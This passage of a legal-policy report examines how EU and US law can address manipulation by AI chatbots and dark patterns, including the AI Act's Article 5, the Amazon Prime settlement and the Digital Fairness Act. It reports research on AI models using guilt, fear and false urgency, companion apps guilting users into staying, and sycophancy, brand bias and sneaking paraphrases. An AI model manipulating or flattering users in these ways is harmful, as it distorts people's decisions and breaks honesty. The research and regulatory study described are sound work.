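A legislature could count messages by operator instead, for example by requiring registration from anyone who sends more than 10,000 automated political messages a week. An operator who wants to send 50,000 could avoid registering by setting up five companies that each send 10,000. A law that counted only similar messages, as the federal disclaimer rule does, would be even easier to avoid.

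The usual way to apply a volume limit is to add up everything sent by companies or accounts under common control. But the authority then has to prove who controls them, which is the hardest part of the Romanian investigation and was also the difficulty with the Hungarian ad networks. Proving that one operator posed as thousands of people also proves the deception, so the number then matters mainly for the size of the penalty. Volume limits therefore work best against operators who don't hide, such as a registered campaign whose texting company bills it by the message.

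The DSA's threshold is harder to evade because it applies to the platform. To get below 45 million users, TikTok would have had to split its EU audience among at least four apps and lose much of what attracts people to it. Even then, a platform keeps its extra duties until it has stayed under the threshold for a year. But people who run fake accounts can more easily move to a smaller platform that has no duty to assess systemic risks.

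## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act is the EU's most direct attempt to regulate manipulative techniques, such as a campaign chatbot playing on a woman's fear for her father to win her vote. A chatbot can do this even if it names its sponsor, discloses that it is a machine, uses no purchased data and writes under a single name. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. Both bans apply only if the influence causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. An authority therefore has to prove actual or likely harm as well as the mechanism, and the harm is usually harder to prove.

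### What Article 5(1)(a) requires

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives the fullest explanation of the ban. It appeared in February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the law differently.

The ban covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system, so it can apply both to the company that provides a chatbot and to a campaign that uses it. It also covers general-purpose assistants and open-source systems. It does not apply to a human canvasser who uses the same techniques.

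For the ban to apply, an AI system must use at least one of three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, for instance by flashing an image too briefly for anyone to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving someone.

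The ban covers hidden manipulation, but it also applies when people know that something is influencing them and can't resist it. A chatbot can therefore break the law even if a label tells users that they are talking to an AI. This scope brings the ban closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues.

The Commission reads "purposefully" more broadly than the word suggests, so a system can break the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate people. This can happen if the system picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because training rewarded them. That could matter for chatbots that use a reward model to pick the most persuasive reply, since such a system might learn to frighten people without being told to. Incidental manipulation does not break the ban if the provider took suitable precautions against likely harm.

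The Commission is similarly lenient about a chatbot's unintended errors if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. However, it does not extend this leniency to systems meant for or used in sensitive areas, which it says include elections.

The technique must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. Following consumer law, an authority normally asks how the technique would probably affect an average member of the group it targets. If the manipulation is closely tailored, the authority can consider its effect on a particular person instead.

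The ban applies only if the technique causes a person to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken. Nobody can observe how a voter would have voted without the chatbot, but the European Commission's guidelines accept evidence that the technique is capable of changing decisions, such as scientific studies or data on the system's real-life effects. This makes the ban much easier to enforce than a rule that requires proof of a changed vote. A court could still demand stronger proof, because the Act's wording is "causing them to take a decision".

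Finally, an authority must show that the changed behaviour did significant harm or was reasonably likely to do so. The victim can be the manipulated person herself, somebody else or a whole group. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A chatbot that encourages suicide meets this threshold, but one that causes a few bruises does not. In less obvious cases, an authority should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects add up over time. It should also consider whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and what the provider did to prevent it.

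The Commission wants authorities to interpret all these conditions narrowly because violations of the bans interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines.

### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

Article 5(1)(b) applies when an AI system exploits a vulnerability that results from someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, whatever technique it uses. An authority must again prove material distortion and actual or likely significant harm, but it doesn't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that children and other vulnerable people already have less of this ability.

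One of its examples is a toy that gives children virtual praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture. Another is a system that advertises predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes. The social and economic category can include extreme poverty, membership of an ethnic or religious minority, debt and temporary unemployment. It does not include loneliness or a sense of grievance, because anyone can experience them. A daughter's worry about her father is presumably excluded for the same reason.

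*Prohibited practices*, a summary by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, mistakenly lists the same conditions for the bans in Article 5(1)(a) and Article 5(1)(b). It includes manipulative techniques in both lists, although only Article 5(1)(a) requires them. A company that relied on the summary would think Article 5(1)(b) was narrower than it is.

### Lawful persuasion

Neither ban covers lawful persuasion. The Commission describes a persuasive system as one that is open about its aims, provides relevant and accurate information, and lets people judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, and compliance with data-protection law counts in a company's favour.

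The guidelines give examples of practices that fall inside and outside the ban. Those in the left column would be legal if they were unlikely to cause significant harm.

| Manipulative, deceptive or exploitative | Outside the bans |
|---|---|
| A companion app makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour | A companion app seems human and keeps users engaged, but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment |
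| A chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam | A chatbot makes factual errors despite its provider's warnings and safeguards |
| A system hides images that steer users towards a choice | A language course uses subliminal techniques with its users' informed consent |
| A seller secretly reads customers' emotions and offers higher prices when they are likeliest to buy | A company analyses customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to improve its support |
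| A system targets poor people with predatory financial products | A bank uses information about age or finances to protect vulnerable customers |

The Commission also describes persuasion as aligning the interests of both parties. That fits a doctor advising a patient better than an election, where a candidate wants a vote whether or not her victory would be good for the voter. Authorities who applied this description literally would have to assess whose interests a political argument serves, so openness and accuracy are more workable tests.

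### A companion that discourages leaving

A woman tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed. It replies that it will be alone all night and begs her to stay, so she chats for another half hour. This appeal to guilt could well be a manipulative technique, and it may have led her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken, but losing half an hour's sleep is not the significant harm that the ban requires.

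An authority would have a better case if the same thing happened every night. Under the guidelines, psychological harm can build up slowly, and short-lived effects can become significant if they recur often. The authority could look for dependence, anxiety or insomnia among the app's users, and it would not have to wait for a suicide, because likely harm is enough. If the company had tested several goodbye messages and kept the one that made people stay longest, its records would be good evidence of its objective, though they might not include anything about users' health.

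Whether a message is illegal therefore depends heavily on who uses the app. Two companies could send the same guilt-inducing message, and only the one whose users were likely to become seriously dependent would break Article 5(1)(a). A rule based only on mechanism would treat both companies alike, since they used the same tactic.

A breach is easier to show if the user is a child. Under the guidelines, humanlike systems can breach Article 5(1)(b) if they foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they stay. The threshold for significant harm is also lower for children. Lonely adults don't get this extra protection, although loneliness may be the main reason they use the app.

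### Whether a changed vote is a significant harm

The chatbot that told a worried voter four true things about a judge and left out two rulings probably meets most of the conditions in Article 5(1)(a). The guidelines cite a Court of Justice decision holding that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The chatbot also exploited the voter's fear and didn't disclose that it was a machine. An authority could reasonably argue that it impaired her ability to make an informed choice.

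The case is much weaker against a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate and persuades people with many accurate, relevant facts. That is close to the Commission's description of lawful persuasion, even if the chatbot changes more votes than the one that frightened her.

An authority acting against the misleading chatbot still has to prove significant harm. The guidelines define such harm by its effects on people's health and their financial or economic interests, and a changed vote does not injure the voter, make her ill or cost her money. The effects on individuals must also be "material and significant in each case", which makes it hard to combine thousands of slightly distorted votes into one significant harm.

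There are some arguments on the other side. The guidelines say that broader societal harms can compound individual ones, citing a recital of the Act that mentions democracy, and they tell authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects. They also list elections among the contexts where AI errors are likely to have serious harmful consequences. Someone could argue that manipulating an election harms everyone who lives under the result, and the ban covers harm to other people and groups.

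But an authority that made this argument would have to explain why the result was harmful. Saying that the wrong candidate had won would be a more partisan judgment than any fact-checker makes. The authority could instead say that the harm lay in distorting the choice, whoever benefited. That would avoid taking sides, but it would make the harm requirement almost redundant, because the authority must already prove distortion. A court that interprets the ban narrowly is unlikely to accept this reasoning.

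The strongest case for applying the ban to elections would be a chatbot that tricked people into missing the vote. An authority could call the loss of a vote harmful without preferring any party, though the guidelines don't list this kind of harm. The ban covers political influence more clearly when it leads to violence. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that exploits migrants' discontent and pushes them towards violent extremism.

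*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, supports this narrow reading. It says the threshold for both bans is high and some of their elements are highly subjective. It also compares significant harm with the "significant effect" that triggers the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and suggests that profiling people for political targeting could have such an effect without causing significant harm.

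A changed vote, then, probably doesn't count as significant harm by itself. This is consistent with the Commission's guidelines, which give no example of a system that breaks Article 5 merely by changing how people vote. The Commission also expects compliance with the TTPA to help keep targeted political ads within lawful persuasion.

### A high-risk class for election systems

Another rule in the AI Act fits the voting case much better. Annex III lists uses that make an AI system high-risk, and point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A chatbot that texts voters on a candidate's behalf would normally be covered, even if its statements are true and it harms no one.

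High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have to assess and reduce risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. Campaigns that use such a system must supervise it and follow the provider's instructions. The logs could be especially valuable because otherwise mainly the voter and the operator would have evidence of a private conversation.

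The class depends on a system's intended purpose, which under the guidelines means the use its provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and documentation. A vendor that sells persuasion to political parties can hardly deny that purpose, but a company that secretly slanted a general-purpose assistant would not disclose it in those materials.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national systems for governance and compliance checks.

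The delay may last longer for some products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems that reach the market before the new date must comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards. A vendor could therefore launch an election chatbot in 2027 and keep selling it without complying, as long as it stayed largely unchanged. But campaign software goes out of date quickly, and switching to a new underlying model might well count as a substantial modification.

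The amendment didn't postpone the existing bans in Article 5. Until December 2027, an authority that objects to a persuasive election chatbot can therefore use the ban on manipulative techniques, which probably doesn't cover changed votes, and the Act's disclosure duties.

### Measuring manipulation

To enforce the ban, an authority needs a way to show that a system manipulates people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports one of the largest attempts to measure this. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

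Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds or compared two invented food supplements. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with a model that had a secret instruction to promote one side. One version of the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, while the other had instructions not to deceive. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

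The researchers used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only the secret goal. The second figure is more important for regulators because it suggests that a secret goal can lead to some manipulation even when nobody asks for it.

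More manipulation didn't reliably mean more influence. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot generally had more effect than the cards, but they didn't differ significantly from each other, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. In other areas, instructions to manipulate did make a difference on some measures, strengthening existing investment preferences in more people and changing more people's choice of supplement.

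The count of tactics is useful evidence of manipulative technique for an authority enforcing Article 5(1)(a). It is weaker evidence of material distortion, because a participant who changed her mind may have responded to a sound argument in the same conversation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. An experiment could better isolate the effect of manipulation by comparing the manipulative chatbot with one that made the same case honestly.

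Significant harm is even harder to test, because inflicting it on participants would be unethical. The researchers used invented products and small bonuses, so their results can't show whether the same tactics would lead someone to lose their savings. An authority would need evidence from real users, such as medical records, complaints or financial losses, and much of this appears only after the harm has occurred.

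Like El-Sayed and colleagues, Akbulut and colleagues want developers to check for both manipulative behaviour and bad outcomes before release, and they cite the AI Act as a law that relies mainly on outcomes. They add that a small harm to each person may add up to a large one for society. These are good reasons to require testing for manipulative tactics, but weaker reasons to ban every system that ever uses one, since even the model instructed not to deceive sometimes did.

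An authority would also need to be careful in applying such results to its own case. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and none of the three countries is in the EU. The model also used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real people, so simulations aren't an adequate substitute for local participants.

### Who enforces the bans

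The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines since 2 August 2025. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including a voter or a campaign group, can complain to a national authority.

The European Commission's *Article 75*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities as it does for the disclosure duties. National authorities also supervise organisations that only use someone else's system. If a political party used ChatGPT to manipulate voters, the AI Office would deal with OpenAI and a national authority with the party.

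Countries have divided enforcement differently. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that France gave both manipulation bans to its audiovisual regulator and its consumer-protection directorate, while its data-protection authority handles several other prohibited practices. Ireland published a bill in February 2026 that would divide enforcement of the prohibitions among its central bank and its workplace, media and data-protection regulators, coordinated by a new national AI office. Regulators who know an industry can then handle its cases, but a companion app that uses children's personal data to manipulate them could fall under several regulators at once.

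A year after the bans took effect, the think tank reported that no authority had announced any enforcement or other regulatory action under Article 5. This is weak evidence that the bans failed, because fines had been available for only about half that time and some countries were still choosing their authorities. Companies may also have changed their products without saying so. But the lack of announced action means that nobody had yet tested the Commission's interpretation of manipulation or significant harm in a public case.

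The 2026 amendment added two bans to Article 5, which since 2 December 2026 have prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these bans if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably does so and lacks adequate safeguards. An authority doesn't have to prove that a particular image caused significant harm, as it would under the ban on manipulative techniques, because legislators had already decided that the practice was harmful enough to ban.

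## Dark-pattern rules in consumer law

Under consumer law, regulators can act against manipulation well before it does the significant harm that the AI Act's ban requires. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over accidental Prime sign-ups and the difficulty of cancelling, although a membership cost only $14.99 a month in the United States. No rule on political persuasion has produced a penalty anywhere near that size. Investigators can also identify dark patterns by going through the screens a company showed its customers, counting the clicks and reading what its staff wrote about the results.

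### What an authority has to prove

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, with a separate test for each. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her choice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can count as substantial injury, and a practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing untrue.

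For subscriptions, the FTC can also use the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which covers online sellers who keep charging until the customer cancels. Courts can impose a penalty for each violation. These penalties matter because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of winning refunds under its general powers.

| Law | What the authority must show | Can it apply if nothing is false or misleading? |
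|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | A practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important | No |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Yes |
| ROSCA | No clear terms before billing details are taken, no informed consent, or no simple way to stop the charges | Yes |
| California privacy law | An interface that substantially impairs people's choices about their data | Yes |
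| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A blacklisted practice, or a misleading, aggressive or careless one that is likely to distort consumers' decisions | Sometimes |
| DSA, Article 25 | A platform interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions | Yes |

California's rule comes closest to regulating mechanism alone. Consent obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count, and a company can break the rule without intending to. The option that protects privacy must not take more steps than the one that gives it up, which an inspector can check by counting. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 for several violations, including a cookie menu that let people accept advertising cookies in one step but required two to refuse them. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay California $2.75 million because a customer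 who opted out of data sharing on one device or streaming service could still be tracked on another.

The 2005 EU directive covers conduct before, during and after a sale. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal to replace it, calls it a "general safety net" that predates influencer marketing and the attention economy. A practice on the directive's blacklist is always illegal. For any other practice, an authority must show material distortion, the test the AI Act later borrowed. The directive's general clause also requires a breach of "professional diligence", roughly the care and honesty a customer can expect from a trader.

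Article 25 of the DSA has the broadest wording of the European rules, but its scope is much narrower than it seems. It covers only online platforms, and it excludes any practice that the 2005 directive or data-protection law already covers. It therefore doesn't apply to an online shop that isn't a marketplace, and it probably doesn't apply to the provider of a standalone chatbot.

### Fortnite, Prime and Uber

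Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds over unwanted purchases. According to the FTC, players could buy an item by pressing a single button while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview the item. Epic received more than a million complaints about wrongful charges. The FTC alleged that the charges were unfair, so it didn't need to show that Epic had made false claims about the items or their prices.

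In May 2024 the Dutch consumer authority also fined Epic, though the amount was much smaller, at about €1.1 million. Part of the fine was for urging children to buy with phrases such as "Get it now", and part was for countdown timers that misled them about how long items would be on sale. EU law forbids direct appeals to children to buy, however good the item is, but the case against the timers required proof that they were wrong.

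The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023. According to its complaint, shoppers without Prime saw a large button at checkout offering free delivery with Prime, and a less prominent link for declining, with wording such as "No thanks, I do not want fast, free delivery". Pressing the button could start a membership that renewed automatically.

Cancelling an Amazon Prime membership took longer than signing up. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Members had to find the process, then get past a reminder of their benefits and a page of cheaper offers before they reached an option that ended the membership immediately. Anyone can check a count like this from screenshots, and the company can't easily dispute it.

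The FTC relied on internal documents to show that the design changed what people did and that Amazon knew, since neither can be established from the count alone. Employees had written that encouraging subscriptions was "a bit of a shady world" and called unwanted ones "an unspoken cancer". The FTC alleged that executives had known for years that people were joining by accident, and had slowed, avoided or undone changes that would have reduced these sign-ups because the changes would also have cost money.

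Amazon's own measurements were also damaging. Business Insider reported in 2022, citing internal documents, that cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point in 2017, after Iliad's launch, because fewer members reached the last page. The figure compares two periods, so something else may have contributed, and some members may have stayed because the reminder convinced them that Prime was worth the money. But a company that tests its pages on millions of customers usually has better evidence of their effect than any outsider could collect, and regulators lack this kind of evidence when a chatbot changes somebody's vote.

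On 17 September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms of Prime. He left the questions of consent and simple cancellation for a jury. Amazon settled on 25 September, shortly after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided whether six clicks to cancel were too many. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people, to show a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling as easy as joining. The total equals roughly three weeks of Amazon's 2024 subscription income, so the required design changes may matter more than the money.

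The FTC made similar allegations against Uber in April 2025. It said that canceling an Uber One subscription could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions, and that Uber had charged some customers without their consent. Uber denied this. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia joined the case that December. The complaint also alleged that Uber exaggerated how much subscribers save, which is an ordinary claim of falsity.

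### The rule that a court threw out

The FTC had tried to turn these principles into a general rule. Its "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024 would have required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. It would also have covered offline sales, which ROSCA does not.

In July 2025, days before the main duties were due to begin, a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule on procedural grounds. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives for any rule with an annual effect of more than $100 million on the economy, and it had skipped that step because it initially estimated a smaller effect. The ruling allows the FTC to adopt the same rule again if it follows the required procedure, and in early 2026 the agency began a new attempt by asking for public comment.

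No federal rule has filled the gap. The FTC enforces ROSCA case by case, and states have their own laws. Since July 2025, California has required many sellers to let people cancel the same way they signed up. In January 2026 the FTC sued JustAnswer, a website that connects people with experts, alleging that it advertised answers for $1 or $5 and then also charged customers a monthly subscription fee. The Amazon settlement shows how much the FTC can achieve without a new rule, but it took more than two years of litigation and binds only Amazon.

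### The X checkmark

The European Commission first found a breach of the DSA on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. About €45 million was for the blue checkmark, under Article 25. The rest was for an inadequate ad archive and for obstructing researchers' access to data.

Twitter, now X, once gave its checkmark to notable accounts after confirming who ran them. It later gave the checkmark to any paying subscriber without meaningfully checking their identity. The European Commission held that this deceived users about which accounts were authentic and exposed them to impersonation and scams. X has challenged the decision in court.

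The decision bears directly on persuasion, because a checkmark affects what readers believe about the speaker, whatever the speaker writes. The badge would have been misleading even on an account that posted only true statements. But the Commission's reasoning was about deception. It accepted that a platform doesn't have to verify anyone, and objected that X implied it had verified these users. The decision therefore does little to clarify the rest of Article 25, which is supposed to cover designs that manipulate people without deceiving them.

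### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that keeps its substance and applies directly in all 27 countries. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission chose a regulation partly because it wants to investigate some widespread infringements itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

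Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes largely from Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 would apply to every business that deals with consumers online. Because the design need only be "likely" to have this effect, an authority would not have to find a customer who was actually misled.

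A general ban still leaves room for long arguments, so the proposal adds a blacklist. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that it has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. Authorities wouldn't have to prove that any of these distorted a decision. The Commission could add new patterns to the digital part by itself, without a new law. That is useful when designs change every few months, but a dispute over this power is expected, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council.

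Two further articles cover subjects that political-advertising law also covers, but they apply only to commerce. Article 11 would require influencers to label each paid promotion as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and brands to ensure that they do. It defines influencer marketing as promoting products for payment, so it probably doesn't cover a candidate who pays influencers for praise. Article 12 would ban traders from using profiling to target ads at people if they use sensitive data or know with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out.

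Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply a year after the law enters into force, and by 2030 at the latest, according to the timetable in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of experts' first reactions.

### Too much law or too little

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, thinks Europe already has these rules. Its paper *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) argues that the DSA and data-protection law already deal with dark patterns and personalised ads, that authorities have yet to enforce those laws consistently, and that the Digital Fairness Act would leave several regulators policing the same conduct.

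The complaint about enforcement is fair, but the complaint about overlap is weaker, because Article 25 excludes exactly the practices that consumer law covers and so leaves a gap for Article 10 to fill. The law firm Goodwin (2025) had described the DSA and the AI Act as deliberately narrow before the proposal appeared. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, thinks the draft fits well into existing law.

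The association's most concrete objection is that blacklisting repeated requests to reconsider a choice could stop a company from reminding customers to turn on two-factor authentication. This is a real problem with a rule that applies regardless of content, since nagging people about security works in the same way as nagging them about a premium plan. Legislators could fix it by exempting prompts that bring the company no commercial gain, but that would create more arguments about what counts as gain.

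Digital-rights groups have the opposite worry. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign network European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the blacklist because authorities have often had to prove unfairness through complicated legal assessments, with unimpressive results. But she objects that Article 17, which covers addictive features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions, mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but decided against it, partly out of concern for business models. She compares the result to cookie banners, which leave people to protect themselves through repeated clicks.

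Her argument is stronger, at least on the evidence from Amazon. If a few extra pages deter people from cancelling a service they pay for, an off switch in a menu will help only the minority who look for it. Her worry that companies could use the switch as a defence is also reasonable, because it is unclear from the draft whether a feature with an off switch can still violate Article 10.

The two sides also disagree about vulnerability. Under the 2005 directive, a person is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The proposal adds any "misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgment. The trade group fears that companies would have to monitor people to learn who is in trouble. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that tiredness or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure. A woman worried about her father might qualify under the new wording, though an authority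 would have to decide whether her worry was grave enough.

Under the draft, a free trial would become a paid contract only if the customer expressly confirmed it at the end. Busch makes the narrower criticism that a seller could avoid this rule by charging €1 for the trial, which is close to what the FTC accuses JustAnswer of doing in the United States.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, would let the Commission update the entire blacklist, including the part on offline practices. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on platform law, had proposed a deeper change, which was to treat exploiting "digital asymmetry" as a breach of professional diligence. Digital asymmetry is the advantage a company has because it knows and controls much more than its customer. This rule would cover manipulation that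 isn't yet on the blacklist, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether they were complying.

### Agents that shop

The proposal's newest rules cover software agents that can make contracts for a consumer. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the consumer would choose on first use whether to confirm every purchase, only certain purchases or none. If the agent's provider earns money from a sale or has another conflict of interest, Article 26 would require the agent to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase, even if she had told it to buy without asking.

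This rule applies however good the recommendation is. An agent that earns a commission on a running shoe must stop and ask the user, even if the shoe is the best in the shop. An agent funded by subscription fees is exempt, so a provider that wants to offer full autonomy has a reason to give up commissions.

Dark patterns can also manipulate AI agents. Longjie Guo and colleagues (2025) built *SusBench* to test whether agents that operate websites fall for them. They inserted nine types of dark pattern into 55 real consumer websites by changing the page code in the browser, and wrote 313 tasks such as booking or buying something. Five agents and 29 people tried the tasks. Both groups were most susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and both resisted the more obvious tricks.

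The comparison is rough because it involved so few people, but it suggests that dark-pattern rules are still needed when an AI agent does the shopping. Regulators could also use agents to screen websites quickly, since an agent can go through thousands of checkouts in the time an inspector needs for a few. It is less clear whether Article 10 protects a consumer whose agent misses a pre-ticked box, because its text refers to deceiving or manipulating consumers. The sensible reading is that tricking the agent also counts as tricking the consumer, who pays for the purchase.

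### A conversation has no screen to photograph

Every shopper in the Prime case saw one of a limited set of pages, and the FTC could show those pages to a judge. But a chatbot generates a new reply each time. An investigator who finds one manipulative message doesn't know whether it is typical, and the company can say that the model will never produce it again.

The obvious substitute for a screenshot is a measure of how often a model uses dark patterns. *DarkBench*, by Esben Kran and colleagues (2025), tested 14 models from five companies with 660 prompts and used three of those models to check the replies for six kinds of dark pattern. It found a dark pattern in 48% of cases on average, with rates from 30% to 61% depending on the model.

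| Pattern | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Brand bias | Favours its own company's products |
| User retention | Tries to build a friendship that keeps the user coming back |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy |
| Anthropomorphism | Presents itself as having human feelings or experiences |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful content |
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase |

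Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%. The prompts were written to bring these behaviours out, so a regulator shouldn't read the 48% as the share of ordinary conversations that contain one. Some categories also stretch the idea of a dark pattern. A clumsy paraphrase earns the company nothing, and harmful content is an outcome rather than a way of steering anyone. Brand bias and user retention are much closer to what consumer law is for, since the company profits from both. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current products, but comparing models on a fixed set of prompts would work just as well for new releases.

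People don't reliably spot these patterns. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Yike Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants manipulative and neutral versions of chatbot replies. Participants often noticed exaggerated agreement, slanted framing or intrusive questions, but sometimes accepted the same behaviour as ordinary help. They also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user. The sample is too small to show how common each reaction is, but the findings suggest that complaints, which alerted the FTC to Epic's purchase buttons, would be a poor guide to manipulation by chatbots. Users may never know that a chatbot flattered them into staying, whereas they know when they have been charged for an item they didn't want.

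The best evidence about a real product concerns AI companions that discourage people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps and found that well over a third drew a manipulative reply, such as one that appealed to guilt or hinted at something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies led people to stay and write up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye, more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment.

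A user's goodbye to a chatbot is a good subject for regulators because, like pressing a cancel button, it happens at a recognisable moment and states what the user wants. An inspector can also say goodbye a thousand times and count the replies. Half an hour of lost sleep was too small a harm for the AI Act, but it might be enough under the Digital Fairness Act because the draft, as Sibony and colleagues note, treats continuing to use a service as a decision that consumer law protects. An authority would still have to persuade a court that a chatbot's words are part of an "online interface". The DSA defines that term to include any software, so the argument should succeed if the new law uses the same definition.

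A false countdown timer breaks the law every time it appears, but it is harder to decide what rate of manipulative replies to allow from a chatbot. Suppose a companion app handles ten million goodbyes a day, and 1% of its replies, or 100,000 a day, are pleas for the user to stay. The app's engineers may not have intended this, and further training may not remove it entirely. A strict ban would penalize the company for every such reply, while a lenient one would let it excuse its most profitable replies as accidental.

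Internal records could settle many such cases, as they did against Amazon. If a company's records show it knew that people were staying unwillingly, it hardly matters that there is no fixed screen to examine. The FTC can demand this kind of information without first accusing anyone. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies with companion-style chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm.

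### How much of this law depends on deception

Much of dark-pattern law concerns false impressions, so it only partly avoids judging truth. The Digital Fairness Act's blacklist includes both practices that create false impressions and practices that work without them. The examples below come from Dolejš, Domínguez de Olazábal and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

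| Banned practice | Does something have to be false? |
|---|---|
| Claiming that a product is almost sold out when it isn't | Yes |
| Sending fake notifications | Yes |
| Making the highlighted option look like the only one | Yes, in effect |
| Presenting a refusal as the wrong choice | Not necessarily |
| Asking again and again for a decision to be reversed | No |
| Making it deliberately complicated to refuse | No |

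The falsity rules in consumer law are much easier to apply than those on political deepfakes. A seller knows how many toasters are in the warehouse, and the number has no bearing on anyone's politics. This is one reason regulators win these cases, and a reason to doubt that they would win similar ones about elections.

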